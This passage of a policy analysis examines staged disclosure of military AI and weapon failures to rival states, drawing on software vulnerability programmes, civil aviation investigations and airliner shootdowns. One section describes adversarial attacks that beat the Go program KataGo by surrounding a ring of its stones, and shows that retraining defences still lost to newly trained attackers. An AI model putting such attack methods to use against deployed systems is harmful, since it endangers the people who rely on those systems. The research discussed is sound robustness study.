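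The faulty patch could explain the later surge without any leak, since attackers could have studied the patch themselves. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025) quotes a security firm's finding that attackers had developed exploits that appeared to get around the July patches. But the faulty patch can't explain attempts made the day before it came out. If those didn't result from a MAPP leak, someone either found the flaw independently or learned of it from a source outside MAPP.

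The timing is weaker evidence of a leak than it looks. Suppose the attackers had found the flaw on their own and were equally likely to make their first attempt on any day from mid-May until the patch. The 14 days after the first MAPP notification make up about a quarter of that period, so the attempt had about a one-in-four chance of falling within them. If a leak was certain to produce an attempt in those 14 days, the timing should multiply the odds of a leak by about four, which would raise an initial probability of 20% to 50%.

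Earlier cases give more reason for the initial suspicion. In 2012 Microsoft accused a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech, of breaking its confidentiality agreement and exposing a major Windows flaw. In 2021, TechCentral reported, Microsoft feared that members had tipped off hackers about a flaw in its Exchange email software. Microsoft had told its top tier of members about the flaw around 18 February and released the patch on 2 March, and its inquiry focused on at least two Chinese companies. That account relied on four people familiar with the investigation and also described only a suspicion.

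In July 2025, without waiting for proof, Microsoft stopped giving proof-of-concept code to members in countries that require firms to report flaws to the government. These members were to get a general written description instead, at the same time as the patch. The current rules, on the programme's FAQ page, allow these firms to receive general information six hours before the patch. More trusted members get guidance 24 hours or five days ahead.

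Microsoft moved these firms from the equivalent of a nearly full failure report to roughly a cause summary, and cut most of the waiting time in which they could misuse the information. A firm with six hours and no code to test can do less to protect its Chinese customers, but Microsoft still sends it something. An official who distrusts a rival could likewise send a less detailed report later, instead of choosing between a full report and none.

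The SharePoint case was also an easier test than a military report would be, because MAPP members had signed confidentiality agreements and had customers who used the software and needed protection. A rival military would have signed no such agreement and would have no customers to protect on the reporting side.

### Reporting rules in China and Europe

The law behind Microsoft's restriction, a 2021 regulation, requires makers of network products to report flaws in their products to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. It only encourages others to report, although Claims Journal describes it as requiring any company or researcher that identifies a flaw to do so within 48 hours. The regulation also forbids giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

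The regulation's text alone may not require a Chinese security firm to tell the ministry about a SharePoint flaw it learns of from Microsoft, because the firm did not make SharePoint. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, argues more broadly in the Bloomberg report that Chinese members have to respond to incentives from their government. If that is right, a Chinese company's promise of confidentiality is less reliable than the same promise from its staff might suggest, whatever the regulation requires.

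The timing of disclosure matters to a military official mainly when the fault is in a commercial model that both countries use. Suppose an American command finds that a Chinese company's open model misreads cargo manifests. Telling the company is ordinary coordinated disclosure and lets it repair the model. But the company would have to tell the Chinese ministry within two days, well before American offices had replaced the old version. The command should therefore protect its own offices before telling the company.

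The European Union has a comparable rule with a shorter deadline. From 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires makers of digital products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a repair or other remedy becoming available. Unlike China's rule, this requirement does not cover flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

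Dozens of security experts objected to an earlier draft in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that governments would hold a running list of unpatched flaws, which hackers could steal and intelligence agencies could misuse. They wanted makers to report only after a remedy was available. The argument for early reporting is that the attackers already know about the flaw, so silence mostly keeps other potential victims from learning about it. The final law kept the 24-hour deadline but allows the authority that receives a warning to delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances.

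The Act excludes products made exclusively for defence, but not the commercial cameras, radios and AI models that armed forces buy. If a military finds attackers using a flaw in one of these and tells a European maker, it may have to assume that several governments will hear about it within days. The European schedule also suggests a pattern for reports to a rival: a bare warning first, then general information, then the full account after a remedy. However, the European warnings go to authorities that are supposed to help with the defence, so there is good reason to send them sooner than a military would want to send anything similar to an adversary.

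### When retraining leaves the flaw in place

Delaying disclosure until a failure is repaired makes sense only if the repair works. In ordinary software, an engineer can often point to the faulty line and show that it is gone. Even so, Silvanovich writes that Project Zero often has to contact a maker several times before they agree on whether a flaw is fixed. Developers of an image detector or a chatbot have no faulty line to remove, so they can only train the system on more examples and test it again, and passing the test does not show what it learned.

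The clearest experiments on this come from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free program, plays it far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength. The attacking program was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. It won by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. A strong amateur on the research team learned the method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

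Tom Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024):

| Defence | Wins for a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Adding examples of the ring attack to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against a series of new attackers | 81% |
| Building a new program on a different kind of network | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the attacks the researchers already knew about, but none stopped an attacker trained specifically against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring. Go should have been a good setting for building a defence, because its rules never change and the programs are extremely strong.

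If engineers retrain a drone's detector and replay the images that fooled it, the detector may get every one right while the weakness remains, and an official could easily misread that result. A better test is to give the repaired detector to a separate team and have them try to produce the same kind of failure in a new way, with roughly the time and computing power a rival would have. If they fail, that doesn't prove the weakness is gone, but it is much stronger evidence than a successful replay.

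The Go results also suggest that the cause summary is more dangerous here than it would be for ordinary software. Knowing that KataGo misjudged rings still helped people attack later versions, even though the exact moves had stopped working. A rival told only that a detector "misjudges partly hidden vehicles" might likewise keep finding new ways to exploit this after each round of retraining. In the invented figures for the decision rule, the repair cut the loss from a successful attack from 3,000 to 300. If retraining left the loss above 1,250, the full report would no longer be worth sending, even in peacetime.

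The attackers in these experiments could practise against a copy of the program as often as they liked, which a rival may not be able to do. A rival that has to practise on drones in the field gets far fewer attempts, and each failure might alert the owner. The results are therefore most relevant to military systems built on commercial or open models, and to drones that a rival has captured intact.

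If retraining doesn't reliably fix the flaw, the military may need to change how it uses the system, for example by requiring confirmation from a second, different kind of sensor or a person's approval for each shot. Such a rule leaves the flaw in the model but can prevent the harm, and engineers can check a rule more easily than a retrained network. If the rule is permanent and crews follow it, an official could reasonably count it as the repair.

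### Units that get the repair late or never

Even a good repair gives no protection until it is installed. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day after the missile struck. Ordinary organisations are slow to fix flaws even when they know that attackers are using them. The Hacker News (2026), citing the telecoms company Verizon, puts the median time to fix such a flaw at 43 days, up from 32 the year before, and reports that organisations fully patched only 26 per cent of these flaws. The same article cites an estimate by the Zero Day Clock project that attackers now take less than a day on average to start exploiting a published flaw.

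Weapons are probably slower to update. Xiao and colleagues expect the greatest danger for equipment such as industrial control systems and medical devices, which can often be updated only in fixed maintenance periods or by the manufacturer. Many weapons have similar limits. A missile may sit sealed in storage for years, and a change to targeting software may need months of new safety tests before commanders can use it. Some weapons will never get the update because an ally bought them and stopped paying for support, or because the enemy captured them.

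If "repaired" had to mean that every unit had new software, the later versions of many reports would never go out. A navy with 200 faulty boats might update 180, take 12 old ones out of service and limit the last eight to sheltered waters, where the failure can't do much harm. It could then fairly treat the force as covered, although only 90 per cent of its boats have the repair. Officials need to know where each unit is and what protects it, because the percentage would be the same if the last eight boats were on patrol near the rival's coast, where they would matter most.

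### A timetable

A military can put these considerations into four stages, each with a condition that has to be met first.

| Version | When to send it | Signs that it went too early |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At once, when the owner knows that the event was unintended | The rival starts probing the unit or place involved, or investigators find that the event was not a malfunction |
| Cause summary | When every unit has interim protection that works | The failure happens again in a protected unit, or a test team works out the trigger condition from the summary |
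| Condition report | When the owner has repaired, restricted or retired every unit, and new attacks on the repaired system fail | A new form of the failure appears, or an unrepaired unit turns up in service |
| Full report | When the owners of related systems have checked them, and nothing has gone wrong since the condition report | A related system, perhaps an ally's, fails in the same way |

The autonomous boat discussed earlier mistakes patrol vessels for hostile craft in heavy rain. If it fires by mistake, the rival should hear within hours that nobody ordered the shot. The notice does not need to mention rain, and it should not include the expected repair date.

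Interim protection is whatever keeps crews and bystanders safe until the repair is finished. During the SharePoint attacks, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to disconnect their public-facing servers if they could not switch on a particular protective feature (*Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities*, 2025). For the boats, the navy could require a sailor to approve every shot in all weathers, which would not reveal that the failure is linked to rain. Keeping the boats in port whenever it rains would protect people just as well, but a rival watching the harbour would soon notice the pattern. The cause summary can follow once every boat has the approval rule, and could say that the software sometimes misclassifies vessels.

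The navy withholds the condition report, which mentions the rain, until the repair is complete. This is risky because if an accident happened before then, the navy would have little evidence to support a claim of malfunction.

A technique from software disclosure could reduce that drawback. Anthropic keeps a public record of hashes for the flaws it finds. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the document, but anyone who later receives the document can recompute the code to check that it matches. A navy could give its rival the hash of the condition report on the first day and the report itself after the repair. If a boat fired in the rain before the repair was done, the navy could reveal the report early to prove that it had described the fault beforehand.

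The navy would need to include a long random number in the document, since a rival could otherwise guess likely sentences and test them against the hash. It would also need to commit to revealing every document eventually. Otherwise it could deposit hashes for 50 imaginary faults and later reveal whichever one suited it.

If one of the warning signs appears, the owner should pause the later stages of disclosure until it knows why. Software practice is to publish sooner. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* cuts the time to publication to seven days when there is evidence that attackers are using a flaw, because the people at risk need to know. For a weapon, those people are its crews, the allies who operate the same system and anyone it might hit by mistake. The military should warn the crews and allies as fast as it can and, if necessary, stop using the weapon, but it has no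 reason to send the rival the next version of the report.

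## What civil aviation shares between hostile states

Countries hostile to one another still exchange detailed findings about airliner crashes under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency now with 193 member states, first adopted the annex in 1951. Aviation also has confidential reporting systems, through which pilots and other staff describe near misses that investigators might otherwise never hear about.

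Most failures that airlines and governments share this way are ones no enemy wants to exploit. Cases in which armed forces shot down an airliner are a better guide for a military, because the failure was the military's own.

### Who investigates a crash

The country where an airliner crashes normally investigates the crash. If the aircraft comes down in international waters, the country that registered it usually investigates. The current edition of ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) also gives the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft a right to take part, even if their governments are on bad terms. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran. Because the aircraft was a Boeing 737, the United States had a right to join Iran's investigation.

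| Role under Annex 13 | State, for Flight 752 | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Where the crash happened | Iran | Run the investigation |
| Registered and operated the aircraft | Ukraine | Take part fully |
| Designed and built the aircraft | United States | Take part fully |
| Lost citizens | Canada, Sweden, Britain and others | Visit the site, receive facts cleared for release and get the final report |

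A state that takes part fully can examine the wreckage, be present when the flight recorders are read, see all relevant evidence and join the discussion of causes. It may not reveal findings without the investigating state's consent, but its representatives can report to their own government so that the government can act on a safety problem.

The final report should contain the facts, an analysis, conclusions about immediate and deeper causes, and safety recommendations. The states that took part get at least 30 days to comment on a draft, and can have their comments attached if they disagree with the investigators on a technical point. The investigators should publish within 12 months if possible, and otherwise issue a statement on each anniversary of the accident. Anyone who receives a recommendation from another state has 90 days to say what they will do about it, or why they will do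 nothing. A military exchange could copy the 90-day rule, since the sender of a warning otherwise has little idea whether it led to repairs.

ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2010), an earlier edition of the annex, says the investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to "apportion blame or liability". Courts may still assign blame or liability separately.

Rivals can accept these rules partly because they fly the same aircraft. A design fault in a Boeing 737 threatens passengers in every country that flies one. Reports of the fault also reach the company that can repair it, through the state where the aircraft was designed. A targeting system that one military built for itself usually has neither this shared risk nor this reporting channel.

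The Chicago Convention applies only to civil aircraft, so the owner of a military drone does not have to report a crash under Annex 13 if no civil aircraft was involved. The annex does apply when a military shoots down an airliner, and the investigators may then need to ask how an air-defence unit works.

Even in peacetime, many states do not publish final reports on air accidents. Mark Searle of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, said in November 2026 that final reports appear for only about half of the accidents investigated under the international rules, according to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). *The Timely Release of Annex 13 Final Reports* (2024), a paper from ISASI, the international society of air accident investigators, reports a higher rate of 74 per cent for fatal accidents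 to aircraft of more than 5,700 kg between 1990 and 2021.

Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation says the usual explanation is a shortage of skilled investigators, but some cases are sensitive because someone may have brought the plane down on purpose. ISASI adds that some states have wrongly assumed that a suspected crime relieves them of the duty to complete a safety investigation. An agreement between rival militaries would probably run into this problem more often, since the first question after many incidents would be whether the incident was deliberate.

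### Reporting a near miss

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew nearly hit high ground on the way into Dulles airport, near Washington, after misunderstanding their approach clearance. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines (NASA, 2021). Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made much the same mistake and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it. The FAA recognised that people would not trust a reporting programme run by the agency that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. A military might get more reports if its personnel could send them to an office outside their chain of command.

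Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and drone crews can all send reports. In return they get limited immunity, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
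- The pilot has no other violation on record from the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

Two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may call the reporter to clarify details. NASA then de-identifies the report by returning the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of submission, deleting its own copy of the identifying details, and eventually destroying the original. Some of the reports go into a public online database, so Iranian or Russian airlines can read about American near misses as easily as American airlines can.

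If a report describes a hazard, NASA can alert whoever can fix it. By the end of 2023 it had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that marked an area closed to aircraft and to move it closer to the runway.

The number of reports is a poor measure of danger because it also depends on how much people fly. It fell by 39 per cent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic cut air traffic. By 2023 it had risen back to 106,087.

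Voluntary reports are also biased towards events people have a reason to report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has broken a rule and gains from immunity, whereas a pilot who is briefly confused by a warning light gains nothing. Suppose there are 100 altitude errors and 1,000 confusing lights, and pilots report half of the errors and one in 20 of the lights. NASA will get 50 reports of each, and the two problems will look equally common. NASA warns users of the database that they can't infer from it how common a problem is, only that it happened at least as often as people reported it.

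The same bias would affect a military's reports on its AI systems. If operators get immunity for their own errors but gain nothing from reporting odd software behaviour, a rival that reads the reports may conclude that the operators are the main problem.

### How much safer sharing has made flying

Flying has become far safer since these systems began. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death per flight fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement.

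It is hard to know how much of this came from sharing. During the same decades, airlines also got more reliable engines, better simulators and collision warning systems. The TWA crash led to ASRS, but American regulators also responded by making airlines fit equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Either the equipment or the reports could have prevented the next such crash. There is no comparison group of countries that flew the same aircraft without exchanging findings.

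The evidence is stronger for individual cases. At Los Angeles, a near-miss report led to a change in the painted markings. But NASA chose that example to show that the system works, and it gives no count of ignored alerts. The TWA crash suggests that a missing warning can contribute to an accident, although some pilots might have made the same mistake even after reading United's warning.

The improvement also came even though many final reports never appeared. Perhaps the missing reports would have added little, or perhaps manufacturers gave the important findings directly to the airlines that flew their aircraft. If the second explanation is right, a military can't expect the same benefit from sending occasional reports to a rival, because the two have no common manufacturer to supply the missing findings.

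The record makes it likely that sharing saved lives, but it doesn't support a specific figure for the safety gain that an official could use in a decision rule. It is weaker evidence still about military AI, where systems differ more between countries and the recipient may be hostile.

### Hiding the people and publishing the cause

Civil aviation protects the people involved in an accident and publishes the technical cause. Under ICAO's rules, investigators may not publish the names of those involved, and states must keep cockpit audio recordings from the public. The final report still explains what broke, under what conditions and why. A report on a faulty valve is just as useful to other airlines without the name of the mechanic who fitted it.

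A military exchanging reports with a rival often has to hide the technical cause, which de-identification leaves in. Details about people and procedures are often safer to share, but crews most want to keep them private. An official who removes the technical cause and keeps these details reverses the aviation practice, and may protect the weapon but harm the person who operated it.

Removing names from a military failure report may not protect the person who wrote it. NASA receives about 8,800 aviation safety reports a month, so a pilot who describes a bad approach in fog could be any of a great many pilots. If a navy has six crews for its new autonomous boats and only two were at sea on the day of an incident, their colleagues can easily guess who wrote the report. A rival that tracks the boats might guess too.

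People who expect a report to hurt them may not write it. ICAO warns that disclosing witness statements and similar records can make people reluctant to cooperate with investigators in future. A sailor who learned that an enemy would read about the navy's mistakes might fear helping that enemy, as well as being embarrassed or punished. Some sailors might stay silent, and others might leave out the most useful details.

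The lost reports count against sharing, although any estimate of their number would be a guess. In the invented figures for the decision rule, sending a cause summary before the repair had a net value of 18 points in peacetime. That gain would disappear if sending the summary led crews to withhold nine reports, each worth two points of safety to the navy. The navy might not notice the loss, because a fall in reports can look like an improvement in safety.

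Armed forces can already protect candour and still tell the public something by holding two inquiries. American law separates a safety investigation of a military aircraft accident, conducted "solely to determine the cause" and prevent similar accidents, from any other accident investigation, according to OpenJurist's *10 USC 2254*. The armed forces can release factual material from the other investigation on request, even before the final report. An early release must not hamper either investigation or compromise national security, and the officials who run the safety investigation may not make it, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the same law.

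A US Air Force safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and its privileged findings stay within official safety channels. A separate accident board gathers its own evidence for a public report. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Weber Aircraft* that the Freedom of Information Act did not require the Air Force to release confidential statements made to safety investigators.

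A military could base its reports to a rival on the releasable inquiry alone and promise its crews in advance that nothing they say to the safety board will go abroad. Crews would find this promise easy to understand, but the releasable inquiry may miss the real cause. If an operator admits to the safety board that the crew had been approving the boat's shots without looking at the screen, the releasable inquiry can't use that admission. It would have to find the same thing in the system's logs or ask the operator again without the promise. The American statute also covers only aircraft accidents, so it would not protect an analyst who admitted to relying on a chatbot's false finding about a ship.

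### Korean Air Lines 007

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed over Soviet territory on its way from Alaska to Seoul, killing all 269 people aboard. The Soviet government at first avoided saying what had happened. Within a week it admitted the shooting and said the aircraft had been spying. Soviet divers secretly recovered the flight recorders that autumn, while the government denied having them.

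ICAO investigated without the recordings, so its first report, in December 1983, could offer only likely explanations for the aircraft's route, including that the crew had left the autopilot holding a constant compass heading. The recordings stayed hidden until after the Soviet Union collapsed. By then relatives, American senators and Russian journalists were pressing for the truth, and Boris Yeltsin's government had little reason to protect its predecessors. In October 1992 it released secret memos about the recorders, and in January 1993 it gave ICAO the tapes, which supported the autopilot explanation.

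The memos show why Moscow had kept quiet. The defence minister and the head of the KGB had advised that Western countries could use the recordings to support their own version of events, and warned of a new wave of hostility to the Soviet Union. They were protecting their story that the airliner had been spying. An enemy could have learned very little about Soviet air defences from the recorders, because they contained the data of a civil airliner.

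Russia also gave ICAO transcripts of Soviet military communications during the interception, which would have been more sensitive in 1983. Nobody is publicly known to have exploited the tapes or the transcripts, but after nine years and the end of the Cold War there was little left to exploit. The delay probably harmed trust more than safety, because ICAO had already identified the autopilot mistake as a possibility.

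### Iran Air 655

The United States released its account much sooner after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. It faced Iran's complaint to the UN Security Council and questions at home about how a modern warship could mistake an airliner for a fighter. On 19 August, less than seven weeks later, the Pentagon published a redacted version of the Navy's investigation.

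The report corrected officials' first-day claim that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The ship's recorded data showed it climbing. The Navy concluded that the Aegis combat system had worked as designed and that the crew had misread the situation under stress. One sailor had probably mistaken a military aircraft's identification signal from the airport at Bandar Abbas for the airliner's, because the sailor had not moved the area the equipment was checking as the airliner flew on. The report also recommended changing the ship's large displays to show an aircraft's altitude.

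This verdict suited a navy that wanted people to trust an expensive new system, and the proceedings by Shoker and colleagues put more of the blame on the system's first identification. Even so, the Navy told everyone, including Iran, about a weakness in how its crews used a fielded system and roughly how the false identification arose. This disclosure was close to what would be a condition report in this exchange, and the United States published it while tanker traffic in the Gulf still needed naval protection.

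The danger of an enemy exploiting that weakness was probably small. To make an airliner look like a fighter, an enemy would have needed the right aircraft in the right place and a crew that repeated the mistake, and the Navy could warn its crews at once. No one is publicly known to have exploited the weakness, but that is weaker evidence, since an enemy that had used the trick would not have announced it.

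The Navy was less open about where the ship had been. American officials first said that the Vincennes was in international waters. In 1992 Admiral William Crowe, the country's top military officer in 1988, acknowledged that it had been in Iranian waters. Its location would not have helped anyone deceive an Aegis crew, but it mattered a great deal to Iran's legal case.

### Ukraine International 752

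Iran took three days to admit that it had shot down Flight 752, killing 176 people. It first blamed a technical fault in the aircraft. On 9 January 2020 the Canadian, American and British governments said their intelligence indicated that a missile had hit the plane, and video of the strike appeared online. On 11 January Iran acknowledged that its forces had fired by mistake.

In July 2020 Iran's civil aviation authority gave a more detailed explanation. The air-defence unit had moved and its crew had not realigned its radar correctly, leaving an error of 107 degrees. The airliner, climbing away from Tehran's airport, therefore appeared to be approaching the city from another direction. The crew tried to contact their commanders, but the message did not get through, and they fired without the required approval. Iran's final report, in March 2021, kept to this account.

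Iran published the trigger condition, presumably because a specific error sounds more like an accident than a vague one does. The explanation did not persuade the countries that had lost citizens. Canadian officials complained that the final report did not explain why the failures had happened and lacked evidence for its conclusions. In June 2021, a Canadian government team found no sign of a planned attack but blamed Iran's civil and military authorities for recklessness. The explanation came from the state that had fired and then falsely denied it, and outsiders could not inspect the radar. The same details would have been more credible if Iran had recorded the fault before the shooting.

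Again, no rival is publicly known to have exploited the disclosure. To do so, a rival would have had to find a recently moved unit whose crew had made the same mistake, and even then the misalignment might have helped or hindered an attack. Iran could also guard against the error by making crews check the alignment after each move. The explanation was therefore fairly safe to publish, although it described a failure in a weapon that Iran was still using.

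Investigators may need more than a state will publish. ISASI accepts that details of military decisions, or of technology with both civil and military uses, may not belong in a public report. It suggests letting a few authorised investigators see them and write a summary for the rest. For Flight 752, a foreign specialist might have examined the radar's records and confirmed the 107-degree figure without passing on anything else. This would have required Iran to trust the specialist and the other countries to trust the summary.

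In March 2026 ICAO approved changes that address part of this difficulty, with guidance for investigations in which a state has a conflict of interest. The state could hand the investigation to another country or a regional body, or invite ICAO or other countries to observe. The changes apply from 23 November 2028. These steps are voluntary, and a government that has just shot down an airliner may well decline them.

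### China Eastern 5735

China Eastern Airlines Flight 5735 crashed in southern China on 21 March 2022, killing all 132 people aboard. Nobody has suggested that a military failure caused the crash, but the Chinese government cited national security when it rejected a public request for information about the investigation, according to AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns*.

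The aircraft was a Boeing 737, so the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in the investigation. China sent the damaged recorders to the board's laboratory in Washington. According to Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026), the NTSB extracted the flight data and wrote a report on them in 2022. It released the report on 1 May 2026 in response to a freedom of information request.

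The flight data show that the fuel switches for both engines moved to the cutoff position while the aircraft cruised at 29,000 feet. On a 737, someone has to pull each switch up before moving it. The control wheel then moved back and forth as the aircraft rolled. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal, that this looked like a struggle in the cockpit. The aviation consultant Tony Stanton cautions in Regan's *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022* that the data don't prove who moved the switches or why. The flight data stop at 26,000 feet. The voice recorder ran longer and might settle the question, but the NTSB sent the audio to China and says it kept no copy.

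China last published an update in 2024, when it repeated that it had found no problem with the aircraft, the crew or the weather. It has therefore missed the anniversary statements that Annex 13 required in 2025 and 2026. As of mid-November 2026, it had not published a final report, according to Claims Journal.

The security at stake seems to be political. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Xi Jinping's government regards major disasters as potential threats to social stability, and officials censored discussion of the crash in the days after it happened. An enemy gains nothing from learning that cutting off the fuel stops a 737's engines. Publishing might encourage another pilot to do the same, but that isn't a military danger, and investigators in other countries have published reports on deliberate crashes.

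The American release also shows that a state that sends failure data to a rival can lose control over their publication. Annex 13 bars a state holding another country's recorder data from divulging them without the investigating state's consent. But under the American law reproduced in ICAO's *United States SIP practices*, the NTSB must release its records on a foreign accident when the investigating country issues its final report or two years after the accident, whichever comes first. For Flight 5735, the two years ended in March 2024, after which the law required release even without China's consent.

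Much like a disclosure deadline in cybersecurity, the law lets an investigating country delay publication but not prevent it. It helped the public learn what probably happened to Flight 5735, but it may also make China less willing to send the next set of recorders to Washington. Before a military gives a rival more than a notice, it should therefore find out which of the rival's laws could force the report's release, and tell the rival about similar laws of its own.

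## Writing and clearing the version a rival may see

An official who has decided to warn a rival still has to get permission and then write the report. The United States publishes many of its rules on this, so it is the example here, with China as the recipient.

### Permission under American rules

Reviewers first check whether the draft contains classified information. Executive Order 13526 of 2009 lets officials classify the vulnerabilities of systems related to national security, which would cover most trigger conditions in a weapon that still has the flaw. The order forbids classifying something just to hide an error or prevent embarrassment, so an official can argue that a notice, or a cause summary about a missing check, should be unclassified. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5200.01* (2016) requires a review before publication even for unclassified text.

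If classified information remains in the draft, the National Disclosure Policy applies. Only officials who need to know the policy can see it, but the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) sets out its five tests. A disclosure must be consistent with US military objectives and with US foreign policy towards the recipient. The recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does. The benefit to the United States must at least equal the value of the information, and the disclosure must contain only what its purpose requires.

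China would almost certainly fail the protection test. A recipient normally agrees to report any leak and to let American security experts review how it guards secrets. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is unlikely to accept those terms. The directive's examples of benefits mostly assume that the recipient is a partner, though an official could argue that fewer Chinese accidents near American ships would also be a benefit. Even when the United States is selling a weapon to a friendly country, officials must withhold the weapon's specific vulnerabilities to countermeasures until the sale is complete.

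Only the Secretary of Defense, the deputy secretary or a special disclosure committee can grant an exception. An annual report to the National Security Council covers these exceptions, according to a handbook chapter hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Most requests start with a foreign disclosure officer, the single point of contact in a Marine command for sharing information with foreign governments, as the Marine Corps Association's *Foreign Disclosure* explains. These officers can release some information themselves, but a report to China would need approval from much higher up.

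The directive also requires officials to get approval before they make any proposal that could lead to a later disclosure of classified information. Giving China the hash of a condition report, with a promise to reveal the report after the repair, would be such a proposal. Officials also can't release another agency's information without that agency's consent. In the case of the Chinese ship, this rule would probably cover the intercepted communications.

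Arms export rules add a separate restriction. The United States has a policy of denying defence articles and services to China, according to FindLaw. The rules also control technical data, which includes classified information about weapons but not public information or general descriptions of a system, according to eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. A full report on a drone would almost certainly count as technical data, while a notice would not. The Department of State's *General Policies and Provisions* (2022) has one section on exceptions and another on transfers by or for the US government. An official might be able to rely on these, but a contractor answering a Chinese engineer's questions shouldn't assume that they apply. If the chatbot in the ship case was a relabelled commercial product, the model itself may not be a defence article.

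Section 1201 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2000 limits military contact with the PLA. Its text, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, bars the Secretary of Defense from authorising contact that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of 12 subjects, including surveillance and reconnaissance operations, advanced capabilities, and classified or restricted information. Because the ban depends on risk as well as subject, a Secretary might conclude that it allows a condition report on a fully repaired system.

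Section 1201 exempts search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations, so if an autonomous boat had sunk a Chinese vessel, the US Navy could probably warn Chinese rescuers that the boat might fire again. The section also covers only contacts between the two militaries. Its terms would not stop a diplomat from writing to the Chinese foreign ministry, although the other rules would still apply. Congress would probably ask questions in either case. The Congressional Research Service (2005) listed compliance with the laws on dealings with the PLA among the issues for lawmakers.

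The table gives the likely effect of each rule on a typical report.

| Rule | Versions it would probably block | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Classification review | Condition report and full report while the flaw remains in service | Declassification, or a new text without the classified details |
| National Disclosure Policy | Any version containing classified information | Approval by the Secretary of Defense, the deputy or the disclosure committee |
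| Arms export rules | Full report, and a condition report with technical detail | Public information, general system descriptions, possibly transfers by the government itself |
| Section 1201 | Condition report and full report, if the armed forces send them to the PLA | Search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations |

None of these rules clearly blocks an unclassified notice, but officials' habit of secrecy might. Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) reports that after CNN's story about the ship, a Pentagon official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged operational plans, citing operational security and internal policy. A notice about the ship would have had to confirm such a plan.

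It may be legally easier to publish a report than to send it privately to Beijing. Once reviewers have cleared a text for publication, it is no longer classified and no longer counts as technical data, and publishing it does not count as contact with the PLA. The Navy's 1988 report on the Vincennes was public, so Iran could read it. The drawback is that every other possible attacker can read a published report too.

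Much less is public about how China would make the same decision. Its Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers secret matters of national defence and the armed forces, and requires organisations to follow state rules when they give secrets to foreigners. It leaves the military's secrecy rules to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The law also covers "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do some harm if disclosed, so even a Chinese report with little detail might need approval. No public text seems to set out tests like the five American ones, or to name who could approve sharing a failure report with a foreign military.

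Chinese officers may also resent the American limits. Zhou (2015), then an honorary fellow at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, wrote that the act containing section 1201 had done more lasting harm to relations between the two militaries than anything else. An American official who sends a report with little detail could mention that the law limits its contents, so the recipient is less likely to take the gaps for an insult or a trick.

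### Borrowing a form

Existing templates for civilian AI incidents can supply many of the fields. Karson and Koh suggest in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the two countries base a shared form on the OECD's Common Reporting Framework, the AI Incident Database and CSET's AI Harm Framework. The OECD's framework has fields for what happened, the harm and its severity, who suffered it, and the model, data and task involved. CSET's framework covers whether the harm is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour.

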